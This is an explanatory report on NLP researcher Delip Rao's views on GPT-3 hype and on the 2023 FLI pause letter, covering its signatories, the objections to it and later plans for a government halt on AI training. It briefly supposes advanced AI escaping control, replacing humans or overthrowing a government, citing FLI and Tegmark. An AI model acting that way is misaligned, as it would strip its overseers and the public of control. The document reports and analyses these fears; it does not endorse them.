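# Delip Rao on the 2023 AI pause letter and later pause proposals

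## What did the pause letter ask for, and who is Delip Rao?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI is a non-profit organisation that has worked on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

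Delip Rao, a researcher in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), comments on AI in a newsletter and on X. Critics of the 2023 letter and later pause proposals mostly argue that nobody could carry out a pause, that a pause would serve particular interests, or that FLI overstated what AI could do. How far each objection applies depends a good deal on the letter's wording, which is narrower in some places than the word "pause" suggests and more open-ended in others.

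### The demand

FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023 and addressed it to all AI labs. It asked that the pause be public, be verifiable by outsiders, and cover all the key actors. The letter contains no procedure for verification. The closest FLI comes is a request for oversight of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, which it lists among reforms for governments and developers to work out together.

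If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It did not say how soon the labs had to act, which governments should step in, or how long the moratorium should last.

GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released it two weeks before the letter became public, and Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, called it the most powerful AI system ever released. During training, a developer feeds the text through the model on banks of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training the largest models takes a great deal of money and a skilled team.

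In July 2020, in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, Rao estimated GPT-3's training budget at roughly 10 to 15 million dollars. OpenAI had used only publicly available data, so he thought others needed only the budget and the talent to copy the model. Talent was harder to find, but he thought Baidu, Google, Facebook, Amazon and a few start-ups could manage it. He also expected the cost to fall significantly within a year. Training a model beyond GPT-4 was a bigger undertaking than training GPT-3.

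FLI also thought that few developers were involved. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, described the call as specific and aimed at "a very small pool of actors". The letter refers to "all AI labs", but the pause would have changed nothing for nearly all of them because they had no means of training such a system.

The letter's case for urgency rested on one claim, that contemporary AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In a footnote, FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues on early experiments with the model. FLI used firmer wording in its later FAQ, calling current systems "already" human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks. In the same answer, it said it was working on the assumption that artificial general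 intelligence (AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task) was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

The more dramatic passages of the letter are questions about whether we should automate away all the jobs and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us. FLI gave no dates or probabilities for these outcomes. It complained that labs were already racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they used. FLI agreed and said that point had arrived.

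### What the pause left alone

FLI wrote in the letter that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. It wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy, among other things. In the FAQ, FLI added that the proposal did not imply a ban on all AI research and development or on the use of systems already on the market. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling access to GPT-4 and improving its safety, and university groups could have continued nearly all their work. Read strictly, the letter would even have allowed a competitor to train a model as powerful as GPT-4, but not more powerful.

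The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" doesn't specify how to measure power, which FLI addressed in its FAQ. It said most researchers regarded the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold, though it gave no figure. The proxy is practical because a developer can calculate the computation before a run begins, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards.

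The length of the pause is less clear than "6 months" suggests. The letter asks for "at least 6 months", while the FAQ says "for 6 months". The letter also states, without giving a date, that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the confidence required should grow with the size of the possible effects. Under this principle, a lab could not have resumed training in September 2023 just because six months had passed. FLI did not explain how the principle and the six-month period fitted together, so readers could fairly interpret the proposal as either a short, fixed break or a halt that lasts until someone meets a standard of proof.

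### What the pause was for

Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this and cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under those principles, AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risk, which is a looser standard than the one FLI borrowed from criminal law.

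Alongside the protocols FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on regulation. Its minimum list was long:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- ways of marking AI-generated material and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm caused by AI
- public money for technical safety research
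- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that FLI expected

FLI conceded in the FAQ that these measures would undoubtedly take longer than six months. For the pause itself, it mainly hoped that the competing companies would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely, and that the proposal would help channel political will.

On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published a fuller programme for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, listed its seven recommendations, which largely follow the letter. In March, FLI had asked for computing power to be tracked. It now asked governments to regulate access to computing power and make third-party audits mandatory. The seven recommendations leave out the letter's call for institutions to cope with disruption.

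FLI also argued that society had halted such work before. In the letter, it gave the examples of human cloning, human germline modification (heritable changes to human genes), gain-of-function research and eugenics. In the FAQ, it relied only on the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists had stopped certain experiments because of possible hazards, and the conference then prohibited some of them and set rules for the others. FLI responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It added that the labs would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

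### Who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio, a Turing Award winner and founder of the Mila research institute in Montreal, and Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, headed the published list. Below them were Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, economist Daron Acemoglu, and AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. Signatories from the AI industry included Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory. According to Perrigo, no OpenAI employee had signed by 28 March.

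More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when news of it broke. The total was 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and had passed 30,000 by 21 September, when FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

The early lists of signatories may not be fully reliable. The name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared briefly, and Perrigo could not verify that every signature was genuine. FLI said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release and that people had maliciously added false names. It said it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. It also acknowledged that some real signatories did not agree with the whole text, so a signature is weak evidence of a person's view on any one proposal, such as a government moratorium.

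### Delip Rao

Rao has spent most of his career in industry, between two periods of university research. The fullest record is Office Hours' *Delip Rao*, an undated profile with a job list that he supplied. He took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, with a thesis on learning taxonomies from text, and moved in 2006 to Johns Hopkins University in the United States. There he took a second master's, completed everything for a doctorate except the dissertation, and researched how to extract information from text in many languages until 2011.

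He then worked at Twitter from 2011 to 2013, on problems including spam and impersonation. O'Reilly's *Delip Rao*, a publisher's biography, describes him as the first machine learning researcher on Twitter's antispam team. In 2014 he worked at Amazon on language understanding for the Echo speaker and its assistant, Alexa. Short biographies such as MIT Technology Review's *Delip Rao* also list Google among the companies where he was a research scientist, but the dated job list shows only two summer internships there, in 2007 and 2009.

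From December 2014 to January 2019 he ran Joostware, a consultancy he founded that did AI research for large corporations and well-funded start-ups. He has also assessed AI companies' technology for venture capital investors, including Andreessen Horowitz. So for several years, part of his income came from companies that wanted to use AI and investors who wanted to fund it.

Rao became more widely known through the Fake News Challenge. *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test* (Fortis, 2017) describes how the research scientist Dean Pomerleau bet colleagues on Twitter that they could not build a machine learning tool to flag fake news, and Rao offered to help turn the bet into a competition. More than 100 teams from 25 countries entered. The organisers realised early on that an algorithm could not flag fake news outright, because machines could not pick up the nuances of language, so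 they set a smaller task called stance detection. Given a claim, a system had to sort relevant news articles by whether they agreed with it, disagreed with it or discussed it without taking sides, so that a human fact-checker could review them faster.

Rao then spent a year and a half as vice president of research at the AI Foundation, where he led work on generating and detecting artificial speech, video and text. He and Brian McMahan wrote a textbook for programmers, *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch* (2019). PyTorch is a widely used software library for building neural networks. He started the newsletter in 2020 under the name of his next venture, Page Street Labs. It lapsed after a few issues, and he revived it in August 2022, seven months before the pause letter. It is now called *AI Research & Strategy*.

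Several biographies still place him at the AI Foundation, which he left in August 2020. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists all three authors at the University of Pennsylvania, with Rao first. Rao and Chris Callison-Burch already had a paper together in 2008, according to the ACL Anthology's publication list, *Delip Rao*. The list also includes two papers from 2023, the year of the letter, one of them on making a language model's written reasoning faithful to how it reaches its answer.

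Public agencies fund much of the current work. *NSF-SciFy* (2025) presents a dataset of 2.8 million scientific claims that Rao built with Weiqiu You, Eric Wong and Callison-Burch. It acknowledges funding from the US National Science Foundation, the research agencies of the American military and intelligence services, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

The 2026 paper is fairly typical of Rao's current work. He and his colleagues collected the web addresses that commercial language models gave as sources and tested whether each one worked. If an address failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, they counted it as invented. The archive misses many pages, so some of the addresses counted as invented may have been real ones that no longer work. Across ten models, they counted between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses as invented. The team then wrote a small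 checking program and let three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use it on their own answers, which cut the share of broken links to below 1 per cent. In a preliminary trial, a smaller model ran the same check but kept giving addresses that the program had already flagged.

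## What has Rao said about the letter, later pause proposals and AI capabilities?

No statement by Rao on the pause letter or any later pause proposal has come to light. His known writing on what large language models can do is mostly from 2020, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-3. The fullest piece is the July 2020 essay in which he estimated GPT-3's training budget, published two years and eight months before the letter. In it, he explained how he thought people should judge claims about a new and widely discussed AI system.

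### Whether GPT-3 was hype

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 came out at the end of May 2020, but the model went viral on Twitter only in July, after people with early access posted videos of what they had built with it. Many researchers, including Rao, used the word "hype" in tweets about GPT-3 to keep expectations down. Sam Altman tweeted that there was far too much hype. In the essay, Rao reconsidered the word and concluded that it was mostly unfair.

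He objected to the word "hype" because it implies that something is getting more attention than it deserves, which gives people a reason to ignore it. He thought GPT-3 deserved attention because it seemed different in kind from earlier models, even though OpenAI had built it in much the same way.

All the GPT models combine the Transformer, a neural network design from Google, with pre-training on unlabelled text. The Transformer learns which parts of a text depend on which others, so engineers don't have to specify those relationships. OpenAI first combined the two techniques in June 2018. GPT-2 followed in early 2019 with ten times the parameters and data. GPT-3 was larger still, and its modified Transformer handled long documents more reliably.

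People had usually adapted a Transformer model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. But from GPT-2 onwards, OpenAI promoted a quicker method. The user shows the model a couple of examples of the task (few-shot learning) or none (zero-shot learning), and the model attempts the task without further training. Neither idea was new when GPT-3 came out in 2020, but Rao thought it was the model that finally made them work.

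Rao cited other researchers' tests as evidence, particularly Melanie Mitchell's experiments with analogies and Yoav Goldberg's with linguistic knowledge. He had not used GPT-3 himself, because he had held off applying for access to avoid being bound by OpenAI's terms of use. He was therefore judging it from the GPT-3 paper, from other people's experiments and from demonstrations that he didn't fully trust.

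Rao was clear that GPT-3 had limits. It did well on some complicated tasks but could fail to learn to reverse a string of characters even after 10,000 examples. He also thought that people who called it sentient or generally intelligent were either clueless or irresponsible. FLI later made the more modest claim that GPT-4's generation of models was becoming human-competitive at general tasks.

### Whose opinion to trust

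Most of the essay describes a method for telling a breakthrough from social media noise before researchers have had time to examine the technology properly. Rao sorted people by how much direct experience or knowledge of the technology they had, and by whether they were promoting or downplaying it.

| | Talking it up | Talking it down |
|---|---|---|
| More direct knowledge | Its creators; inventors who see applications; researchers who hope it will unblock their own work; a few who understand something early | Researchers whom earlier promises let down; researchers tied to their own past work; people who find it too slow or expensive |
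| Less direct knowledge | Investors; people who can suddenly do something for the first time; people showing off early access; futurists | Cynics, contrarians and negative campaigners; people who repost whatever their favourites say |

Rao counted talking a topic down, from mild hedging to outright viciousness, as part of the buzz, because even a dismissal spreads the topic on a social network. He also warned against people at either extreme who would take up any subject to attract attention. He thought people in the cautious middle didn't help much either, since they said little or were waiting for more information.

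He told readers to ignore people who dismissed GPT-3 without knowing much about it, and he saw little to learn from futurists or people showing off their early access. He advised paying close attention to reputable researchers' claims about their own models and checking them against other researchers' work, but taking a press office's claims with "a fist of salt". He thought investors often relied on one another's enthusiasm and had large followings, so their posts made a technology look more important than it was. First-time users could help show who might buy a product, but they couldn't say much about where the technology stopped working.

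Rao called the grid a thinking device and said that some of the positions on it reflected his own bias. Its bigger weakness is that it sorts speakers without testing their claims. Someone who plays down a model because they are stuck in their old work can look exactly like someone who has found a real fault in it. Rao partly acknowledged this when he wrote that people let down by earlier promises usually knew what they were talking about, which made their opinions harder to ignore. The grid can help a reader decide whom to hear first, but settling a disagreement between two experts still takes experiments on the model.

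### Demonstrations and investors

Rao was most suspicious of the videos. OpenAI had said little directly about GPT-3 but had given early access to selected people, whose videos became its advertising. Most of those he saw came from alumni of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, though he admitted he had no data on this. He thought the strategy was very clever and recommended it to other companies that build tools for creators.

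The videos showed results their makers had picked as the best, and they did not show the model working in real time. Anyone who used GPT-3 directly would find it less magical. Rao suggested treating the videos as the upper bound of what was possible with the technology of the day, and added that there was still a long way to go to reach it. This rule is sensible for a product that someone is trying to sell, but it is less safe for judging capabilities, because the first people to try a model may not have discovered the best ways to use it.

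He had less patience with the financial excitement, although he had assessed AI companies for venture capital investors. When someone wrote that GPT-3 would be the next Bitcoin in value creation, he called the claim absurd. He argued that if the model made it easy for anyone to build a product, it also made it easy for competitors, so success would depend on the rest of the business. The excitement reminded him of the early days of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), when just putting the term on a start-up's slides was a good way to raise money.

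He made two sceptical predictions. He offered to bet anyone that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, would still be full of human coders several years later. He also recalled that people had once expected generative adversarial networks, an earlier method of producing images, to replace artists or flood the market with computer-made art, and said he doubted it would happen. He was right to doubt that method. But by 2022 image generators that work differently, such as Stable Diffusion, were producing enormous numbers of pictures, so the general prediction he had dismissed largely came true within about two years.

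### The risk of dismissing too much

In the essay, Rao was at least as critical of people who underrate new technology, and he used himself as an example. In 2012 a deep learning system won the ImageNet competition, an annual image recognition contest, by a wide margin. Many researchers, including Rao, saw the margin as a continuation of ordinary progress, and he did not correct his view until 2013 or 2014. He also mentioned that Eugene Charniak, an older researcher in his field, had admitted a similar mistake in the preface to a deep learning textbook.

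This is the clearest change of mind in his writing on AI, and it happened about nine years before the pause letter. It also explains why he was uneasy about the word "hype", which he had used only days earlier. He suspected that researchers who called GPT-3 "just another language model" were repeating the mistake of 2012, though he thought the new shift was less dramatic. He partly blamed OpenAI's paper, which stressed that GPT-3 used the same model and architecture as GPT-2.

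Rao gave a similar answer to people who rejected GPT-3 because it was slow or expensive. He agreed that it had these limits at the time, but wrote that scientific progress would remove many of them, so they were a poor basis for judging the technology's value.

### What he expected next

Rao advised keeping a person involved when using the models of 2020. He thought it would be "an overreach" to call them autonomous and just as silly to refuse to use them because they made errors. He suggested, for example, a business in which GPT-3 and human workers would together label data that others could use to train smaller, conventional models. His remark about autonomy included the word "today", so it would be wrong to quote it as his opinion of GPT-4 or later models.

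His forecast was bolder. He saw GPT-3 as part of a wider move towards systems that learn from unlabelled data, and he expected that move to change all of AI. He predicted that few-shot learning would spread from text to images, speech and video early in the decade, and that many companies besides OpenAI would offer it. He was broadly right. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, could take images as well as text, and it too was pre-trained on unlabelled data.

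Rao also thought that the spread of these products would make some problems more urgent, including bias, fairness, explainability, transparency and the need to counter hostile uses of machine learning, a subject of his earlier work on fake news and artificial speech. He proposed no limits on training larger models in the essay, but its subject was how to interpret the excitement over GPT-3, not how governments or companies should control AI.

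In 2020, Rao complained that OpenAI was holding back external research by letting outsiders send text to GPT-3 and read its output, but not examine the model itself. He hoped that OpenAI would open some models to closer study, or that others would reproduce them as open source, so that researchers could understand them better.

### From the human brain to "Human-on-Human violence"

Rao wrote about GPT-3 twice more in 2020. In August he used a viral post as an example of the excitement about it. In November he described comparisons between models like GPT-3 and the human brain or human intelligence as "flawed in a unique way". That remark and the letter's phrase "human-competitive" are about different things, because a model can match people's results on a task without resembling a brain. Rao was also writing more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-4.

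When Rao revived the newsletter in 2022, he first summarised the main points of the earlier issues as groundwork for the new ones. He evidently still thought them worth building on, even after about two more years in which he could watch the technology improve.

Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists several of his later issues without dates. In one, he wrote that two films with overlapping plots were playing at once on academic AI Twitter, "AI vs. Humans" and "Human-on-Human violence". The second title could refer to researchers attacking one another or to people using AI to hurt other people. Both readings fit the arguments of 2023, when researchers were disputing the dangers of AI and each other's motives, but the joke doesn't show which side he took or whether he had the pause letter in mind.

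Another issue belongs to a technical series on the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI. A third begins with the arrest of a Google engineer over the company's AI secrets. Rao first guessed that someone had leaked the weights (the trained parameters) of Gemini, Google's family of language models, which he considered "Not great, but not terrible either". Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model once its weights are public, and FLI's letter had asked for ways to trace leaked models. Rao's reaction suggests that such a leak did not worry him much, but it was a passing thought about a leak he had only guessed at from a headline, so it is weak evidence of his views on open-weight models.

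## How well do the three objections hold up?

Rao is not known to have made any of the three objections, which came from other people. Soon after the letter appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported it, reviewed the arguments of about a dozen critics in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Rao was not among those critics. Mowshowitz thought some of the objections were reasonable and others were poor.

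### What AI could do

FLI opened the letter by stating that extensive research has shown that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. In a footnote, it listed twelve works, including books by Russell and by its own president, the physicist Max Tegmark. For the separate claim that current systems were "becoming" human-competitive, it cited only OpenAI's report and the *Sparks* paper. OpenAI was describing its own product, and the *Sparks* researchers worked for Microsoft, which backed OpenAI. FLI could hardly have found much independent testing so soon after GPT-4's release, but it didn't warn readers about the lack of it.

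Four researchers objected to FLI's use of their work, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* on 31 March 2023. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, with Angelina McMillan-Major. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a joint statement by these three and McMillan-Major. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what automated systems could do and led people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic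 Parrots* gives their priorities as transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The fourth researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued in a 2022 paper that AI could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to make such risks worse.

Tegmark replied that when FLI cites someone, it claims only that they endorse that one sentence. This defense fails for *Stochastic Parrots*, because the sentence contains the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which the paper's authors rejected. The defense is a little stronger for Dori-Hacohen's paper. If ordinary AI can make those dangers worse, more capable AI presumably can too, although she had not set out to show that. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood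 by the letter.

The Future of Life Institute also argued in its FAQ that AI could do harm whether or not general intelligence was near. Its example was a drug-design model that researchers had used in 2022 to generate new biochemical weapons. That is a reason to regulate AI, but a weak reason for this pause, which would not have applied to such a specialised model.

Even some of the letter's supporters thought GPT-4 itself had limits. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT course paper on the early signatories, quotes Russell's view that GPT-4 was "limited in its ability to form and execute complex plans", though later releases might not be. The critics therefore had a fair point about March 2023. The word "becoming" makes FLI's claim somewhat easier to defend, but two early reports from OpenAI and its backer were weak evidence for so broad a claim.

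FLI's forecast about GPT-4's successors has held up much better. In the July 2025 newsletter issue *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark reported that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 72.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. GPT-4.1, a later model in the GPT-4 line, scored 54.6. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 75. In the previous issue, Clark reported that an automated security tester from the start-up XBOW had reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where thousands of human researchers compete to find software flaws. Models have improved further since then.

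In March 2023, Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported that one camp of critics dismissed ChatGPT as auto-complete on steroids. That view has held up poorly. Rao warned in 2020 against dismissing GPT-3 in much the same way.

Fast progress doesn't prove the letter's more alarming suggestions, though. Mowshowitz himself thought a system like GPT-5 was unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could stay able to restrain AI, describes a regime that would let people keep using existing systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous".

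Tegmark also had a short timetable. He said in an interview for Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that the latest prediction for artificial general intelligence was 2026, with superintelligence expected within a year of it. At the end of 2026, AI systems are far ahead of GPT-4 but do not yet meet FLI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which was matching the best humans at almost every task.

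Test scores can't settle the argument about priorities either. Bender and her colleagues could accept every result above and still want regulators to start with the harms AI is already causing.

### Whether anyone could carry out a pause

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, wrote that only governments could realistically stop all teams from scaling up language models, and that it would be awful policy for them to step in. Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House science and technology office, told Axios that people talked about pulling the plug but she wasn't sure there was a single plug. In *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, Mollman (2023) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI start-up Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable".

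Mowshowitz answered that the letter asked for less than many critics supposed. By his count, at most four organisations could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, and they only had to agree not to. This first step needed no law, so objections to the harsh measures a government ban might require did not apply to it. He also thought training was the best place to intervene, because it is slow, expensive and needs specialised equipment, while small groups can easily build on an existing model.

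This is a good answer to people who read the letter as draft legislation, but it doesn't address the government moratorium that FLI proposed as a fallback, which Ng had objected to. Mowshowitz also called it "simply false" that companies could not legally agree to a pause. He didn't discuss competition law, the most likely legal obstacle to an agreement between rivals to hold back their products.

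Four developers are few enough to negotiate with, but someone still has to check that they keep to an agreement. Altman said an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company was not and would not be for some time. If he was right, the people asking for the pause did not know whether the leading lab was doing what they wanted it to stop.

Developers also had little reason to stop unless their rivals did. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called this a collective action problem. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies didn't trust one another to stop.

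Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. Tegmark thought this problem was overhyped. He argued that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had, and that its government was terrified of a company building a superintelligence that could overthrow it. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments could slow down releases. The approval process shows that Beijing can control its companies, but not that it would hold back their training in a race with the United States.

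FLI's reply that six months was too short for anyone to catch up was plausible in 2023. But by July 2025, Clark judged that Kimi K2 was only a few months behind the leading American models, and its developer, Moonshot, had published the weights. An American pause of six months might now be long enough for a Chinese company to catch up, and many more than four organisations can train a model beyond GPT-4. Mowshowitz's argument was reasonable for 2023, but it would not support a new proposal on the same terms.

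### What happened after March 2023

No developer paused. Gizmodo (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun, as OpenAI pressed ahead and Meta and Amazon put more resources into AI. When the six months ended, Google was preparing to release Gemini and OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3. Tegmark told the *Guardian* that the competition was "a race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. In October, he told US senators in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) that investment and the pursuit of profit were driving companies to build the most powerful systems they could at the expense of safety.

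The letter's best-known supporters did not expect a pause either. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" but had wanted to put his view on record. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

Struckman and Kupiec found much the same among less famous signatories. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Many signed to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to prod regulators or to get the public's attention. The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may not be typical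 of signatories.

Many signatories, then, agreed with the critics about feasibility, which makes another worry, about credibility, more serious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the critics in Mowshowitz's post, thought that calling for a pause so early was crying wolf and would interfere with later warnings. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, told Axios that FLI had undermined its credibility with the developers it needed to persuade. Asking for a pause that its organisers did not expect to get probably did not help FLI's credibility with those developers.

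The letter may still have achieved some of what Tegmark wanted. Over the next six months, the US Senate held hearings, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain arranged an international summit for November. Axios thought the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. But people were also reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, so nobody can say how much the letter added. In September, Gary Marcus complained in a statement to the Future of Life Institute that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

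These events are evidence about a voluntary pause among competitors. No government tried to impose a moratorium.

### What a government halt would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the fullest account of the tools governments would need. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They graded 35 measures, in six groups, for technical readiness. Fifteen faced no technical hurdles, twelve needed significant work, and eight lacked even a working prototype.

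| What governments would control | Examples with no technical hurdle | Examples with no working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip factories | Spotting new factories; shutting factories down in a way others can verify | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Use of computing power | Setting limits for training runs; controls at data centres | Controls inside the chips; monitoring software; limits on consumer hardware |
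| Developers and their models | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluations; espionage | Automated auditors |
| Spread of models | Restricting who can use them; limiting open releases | Models that run only on certain chips; models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; instructing models not to speed up AI research | None |

The grades cover only technology, not politics. Governments already know how to spy on companies and follow researchers, but voters or rival states might not accept it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development. They argue that waiting would make the eventual controls more invasive, and that most plans for a halt depend on some measures that are far from ready.

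Barnett and colleagues' main point of control is the supply of advanced chips, which come from a few dozen factories. Tegmark made a similar argument in 2023, when he compared access to chips with access to enriched uranium and said that the largest computing sites were detectable from space. Barnett and colleagues also propose halting production of new AI chips, which rival states could easily check from outside because chip factories are large, expensive and hard to hide.

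Such a halt would also reduce what critics call hardware overhang. If developers stop training while factories keep making chips, the first training run after the pause could be a sudden and risky jump. Mowshowitz took this seriously for long pauses but not for a six-month one. Barnett and colleagues' forecast supports his view. They expect AI computing power to grow tenfold over two years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in six months.

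Controlling chips would not be enough if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer of them. Tegmark expected that they eventually would, and noted that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. MIRI's later paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on research. *The Closing Window* combines a limit on training with restrictions on research that would weaken that limit. Governments would then police research as well as data centers, which goes far beyond what FLI asked for in 2023.

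Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, according to *The Closing Window*, governments would have to monitor its use, even on small clusters of chips, and might find that prohibitively difficult. It would be far easier never to train the model. But governments would then have to act before anyone could point to the dangerous system, when the political case is weakest. Mowshowitz had no idea how to enforce a lasting ban without what he called "dystopian nightmares", and the objection that a pause is unworkable is much stronger against such a ban than against the six-month agreement he was defending.

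### Whose interests a pause would serve

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Diomidis Spinellis argued on 30 March 2023 that the pause would hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. He agreed that the letter had identified real risks. But because FLI had set the limit at GPT-4's level, other companies could keep improving their models until they matched GPT-4, and some of those companies employed people who had signed the letter. If FLI really wanted to reduce the risks, he wrote, it could have set the limit much lower and asked for a longer pause, since six months was too short for democracies to pass the regulations it wanted.

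Rao was right about how the limit worked. A lower limit would have been fairer to OpenAI, but it would have covered many more companies, and the small number of developers was the best reason to think a voluntary pause was possible. FLI also had a reason unrelated to market share to draw the line at GPT-4, since it was mainly worried about larger systems that did not exist yet.

Mowshowitz doubted that rivals would gain much. During the pause, OpenAI could have kept collecting data, refining its methods and connecting GPT-4 to other software, then trained a better GPT-5 six months later. He thought a lead that could disappear in that time wasn't worth much. This was a guess about a fast-moving market, and it is awkward for the letter's supporters, because a pause that barely sets the leader back also does little to slow AI down. Mowshowitz accepted that and valued the pause mainly as practice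 in cooperation.

Musk fits Spinellis's argument better than anyone else on the list. In 2023, the year he signed, he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI in developing language models. Reuters described his foundation as a major donor to FLI, and Fox Business reported that he had given FLI 10 million dollars in 2015 and was an external adviser. Tegmark called the idea that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor "hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Musk also admitted that he expected nobody to agree, which makes it less likely that he signed to hold OpenAI back, although signing could have suited him in other ways.

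Mostaque of Stability AI and the three signatories from DeepMind had a commercial stake too, though one of the three, Victoria Krakovna, had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Craig Peters ran Getty Images, which sells photographs and so had its own reasons to worry about image generators. But the institute also listed as signatories John Hopfield and Andrew Barto, emeritus professors who had long researched learning machines and had no obvious interest in helping anyone overtake OpenAI.

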